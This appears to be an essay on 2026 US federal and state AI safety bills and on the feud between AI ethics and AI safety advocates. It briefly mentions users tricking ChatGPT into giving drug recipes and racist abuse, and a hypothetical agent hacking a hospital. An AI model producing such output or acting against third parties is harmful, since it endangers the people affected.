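Legislators have to be more specific than the people who sign open letters. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

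| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm to third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

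The proposals are mainly about extreme risks, but people can support them for other reasons. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says the SAFE AI Act would require companies to report incidents and be more open about their work. Jacobs herself argues for it on the grounds that no industry should police itself. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, mentions the threat to humanity but also recalls that Congress failed to regulate social media, a point that a parent who has never thought about superintelligence can agree with.

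The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. That would presumably include an agent hacking a hospital, but it might not include a hiring tool that ranked women lower while doing the job its owner bought it for. The bill would therefore do more for victims of runaway agents than for victims of discrimination.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which may be their most important feature for people who worry about present harms. By contrast, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, combined federal rules on catastrophic risk with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. Saxena reports that the ban would have covered a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. States would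 have remained free to regulate how people use AI.

Some people who fear catastrophe rejected this trade, though it should have appealed to them if catastrophe were their only concern. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the ban, saying that states had already done "far more for Americans on issues like child safety and consumer protections" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the part about state laws. These critics may have objected partly to protect their own cause, since the draft would also have replaced state laws on catastrophic risk.

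In September 2026, 20 organizations sent the Senate a joint letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signers included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but also Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, and Common Sense Media, which works on children's use of media. They asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. By signing, groups that focus on consumers and children endorsed the statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks."

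The letter shows that cooperation is possible, but also that it can leave out some people's concerns. The signatories wrote that extra safety requirements for children's chatbots deserved attention, but did not include them in their minimum demands. Neither DAIR nor the AI Now Institute signed. Someone who studies discrimination could fairly say that the coalition had brought together several concerns but had not included theirs.

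Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, has tried both to combine the concerns and to separate them. His 2026 bill would have required the largest developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots that children could use, a child protection plan. It passed a state House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

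At a debate in December, Fiefia said that states should handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports the industry's reply that companies would face contradictory rules. For instance, some laws require them to check users' ages, while others limit the personal data they could use to do it. Fiefia's proposal divides concern between governments rather than between people. Each level of government could specialize, as long as neither stopped the other from acting.

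### A council with two factions

The two sides could both gain by cooperating. Suppose 30 of a council's 100 members want a rule against biased hiring software, another 30 want safety tests for advanced AI, and the other 40 oppose both. Each rule gets only 30 votes by itself, but a bill combining them gets 60 and passes. The two factions are less likely to write that bill if their members have spent years insulting each other.

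The deal works only if each faction prefers the whole package to no law. Suppose ten members who care about bias decide that the safety tests would protect large companies from competition, and they vote against the bill. The bill now has 50 votes out of 100, one short of a majority, so both rules fail. It therefore matters whether the two concerns merely differ or actually conflict, because members can vote for a rule they consider pointless but have little reason to vote for one they consider harmful.

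The result also depends on the other 40 members. If 25 of them would support the rule on hiring software by itself, it passes with 55 votes and its supporters don't need a deal. They might still agree to one out of goodwill, which hostility also destroys.

Packages are hard to keep together in real legislatures. If the factions vote on two separate bills, the side whose bill passes first can break its promise to support the other. The Great American AI Act began as a single 269-page draft, but it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. By mid-September most of the bills had passed a committee, but the one on catastrophic risk was still waiting for a hearing.

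A deal takes time as well as votes. Someone who fears extinction would have to spend time on a rule against biased software when they could have spent it on safety tests. And someone who thinks AI does modest harm and a lot of good may not want an alliance against AI companies at all. Similarly, a person who wants wind turbines to kill fewer birds need not join a campaign against wind power. Cooperation is most attractive to people who think, for whatever reason, that the companies are taking unacceptable risks.

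In the next Congress, party will probably matter more than the division between AI ethics and AI safety. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax," according to WLRN. Ending the rivalry between the two research communities would help, but any of the three proposals would still need Republican votes, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

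### Why the two sides quarrel

If both sides could gain by cooperating, their hostility needs an explanation. Häggström writes that the AI safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about the work of AI ethicists, only about ethicists' demands that talk of extinction stop. His sympathies and choice of acquaintances may have affected what he heard.

Häggström offers three psychological guesses about the conflict and calls them the most speculative part of his essay. Some ethicists may have begun their talks by joking about the *Terminator* films to seem sensible, and repeated the joke until they believed the subject was silly. Others may see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups, which makes it hard to think about a danger that would kill both. His own side's use of longtermist arguments may also have put ethicists off.

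He looked for psychological causes because, in his experience, ethicists who dismissed the danger rarely gave good arguments. That reasoning is weaker now that Narayanan and Kapoor have published long and, whatever their flaws, careful arguments that the danger is low.

A writer who is very worried about extinction has suggested that the quarrel is really about group status. If governments act to prevent extinction, they imply that people like Yudkowsky were right and people like Gebru were wrong. The public may then trust Yudkowsky's allies more and Gebru's allies less on every subject, including bias. If so, action against one danger could hurt the campaign against another, even if there were enough money and attention for both.

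This would also explain the pattern that puzzled Alexander. Nobody calls police incompetence a distraction from police corruption, because the same people usually campaign against both, and any respect they win helps both campaigns. But it sounds natural to call the war on drug cartels a distraction from treating addiction, because in America supporters of one policy tend to be political opponents of those who support the other. The writer doesn't claim that anyone reasons this way consciously.

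This explanation is weak in that it guesses at motives. One reader replied with a story about a police reformer who finds the newspapers full of warnings that demons are possessing police officers. The reformer would call the demons a distraction from corruption simply because demons do not exist. Critics who consider superintelligence a fantasy may reason the same way. They may also fear looking foolish if they join in the warnings and nothing happens, or believe that the AI safety movement has done more harm than good, for example by helping to start OpenAI.

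The writer answered that people are usually more polite about their allies' mistakes. A reformer who liked the demon hunters would praise them for questioning the police and then try to interest them in corruption. That is a fair point, but it shows only that critics dislike the other group. They may dislike it because they think its beliefs are false and its proposals dangerous.

Some critics also don't behave like rivals for status. Marcus, who thinks that AI will not kill all humans, defended Coxon against personal attacks, and Acemoglu signed a statement that Hinton also signed. Even a correct account of people's motives would not show whether superintelligence is dangerous or whether worrying about it does harm. Either way, the writer is right to advise arguing for work on extinction without saying that people should do it instead of work on present harms.

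Other attempts to reconcile the two sides have treated their dispute as one about timescales. Häggström cites a 2023 paper by Henrik Sætra and John Danaher, *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, as an example of the "short-term" and "long-term" labels he wants people to abandon. If the two sides had differed only about how far ahead to look, the dispute should have faded as forecasts of transformative AI moved from decades to years, but it flared up again in September 2026.

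### The case for confrontation

Häggström wants AI ethics and AI safety to unite against accelerationism, the view that too much caution and regulation is the greatest threat to a good future with AI. He admits that the three groups have also paired up in other ways. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell faced Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with LeCun and Mitchell arguing that AI posed no existential risk.

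Émile Torres, a critic of the AI safety movement, thinks that AI safety and accelerationism are natural allies. Both grew out of a group of movements that hoped technology would transform humanity, and Torres expects safety researchers to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they can control it. If Torres is right, an ethicist who opposes superintelligence altogether would be foolish to stop criticizing safety researchers for the sake of unity. Häggström rejects this conclusion but sees some evidence for it, since the heads of the three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and went on racing each other.

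Confrontation can also expose conflicts of interest that polite cooperation might hide. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. To Hashim, the company's business interests seemed to have won out over its concern for safety. Anthropic presents itself as the company that cares most about safety, so AI safety advocates had good reason to treat it as an ally, but many of them criticized the draft too, and lawmakers were better informed as a result.

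Complaints about who is missing from a discussion can change what people propose. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would partly answer the complaint that executives and technologists dominate AI policy. The proposal, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would require AI companies to have a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist on their boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also need federal approval. A lawmaker who listened only to safety researchers might have thought of the specialist and the approval, but probably not the union seat.

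Other kinds of confrontation are less useful. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres spend many pages linking the AI safety movement to eugenics and racism. The history may be accurate, but a bad origin doesn't show that an audit or a safety test would do harm. Dwelling on it may also drive away people whose votes or expertise the critics will need. When asked what humanity should do now, Torres said that little remained except "pointing the finger" at those responsible. This leaves out demanding better rules from the companies, which both communities have reason to do. In December 2022, after users had tricked ChatGPT into producing drug recipes and racist abuse, Alexander wrote that people who want less racist AI and people who fear killer machines "need to get on the same side right away." He reasoned that neither group would get what it wanted until the companies could control what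 they had built.
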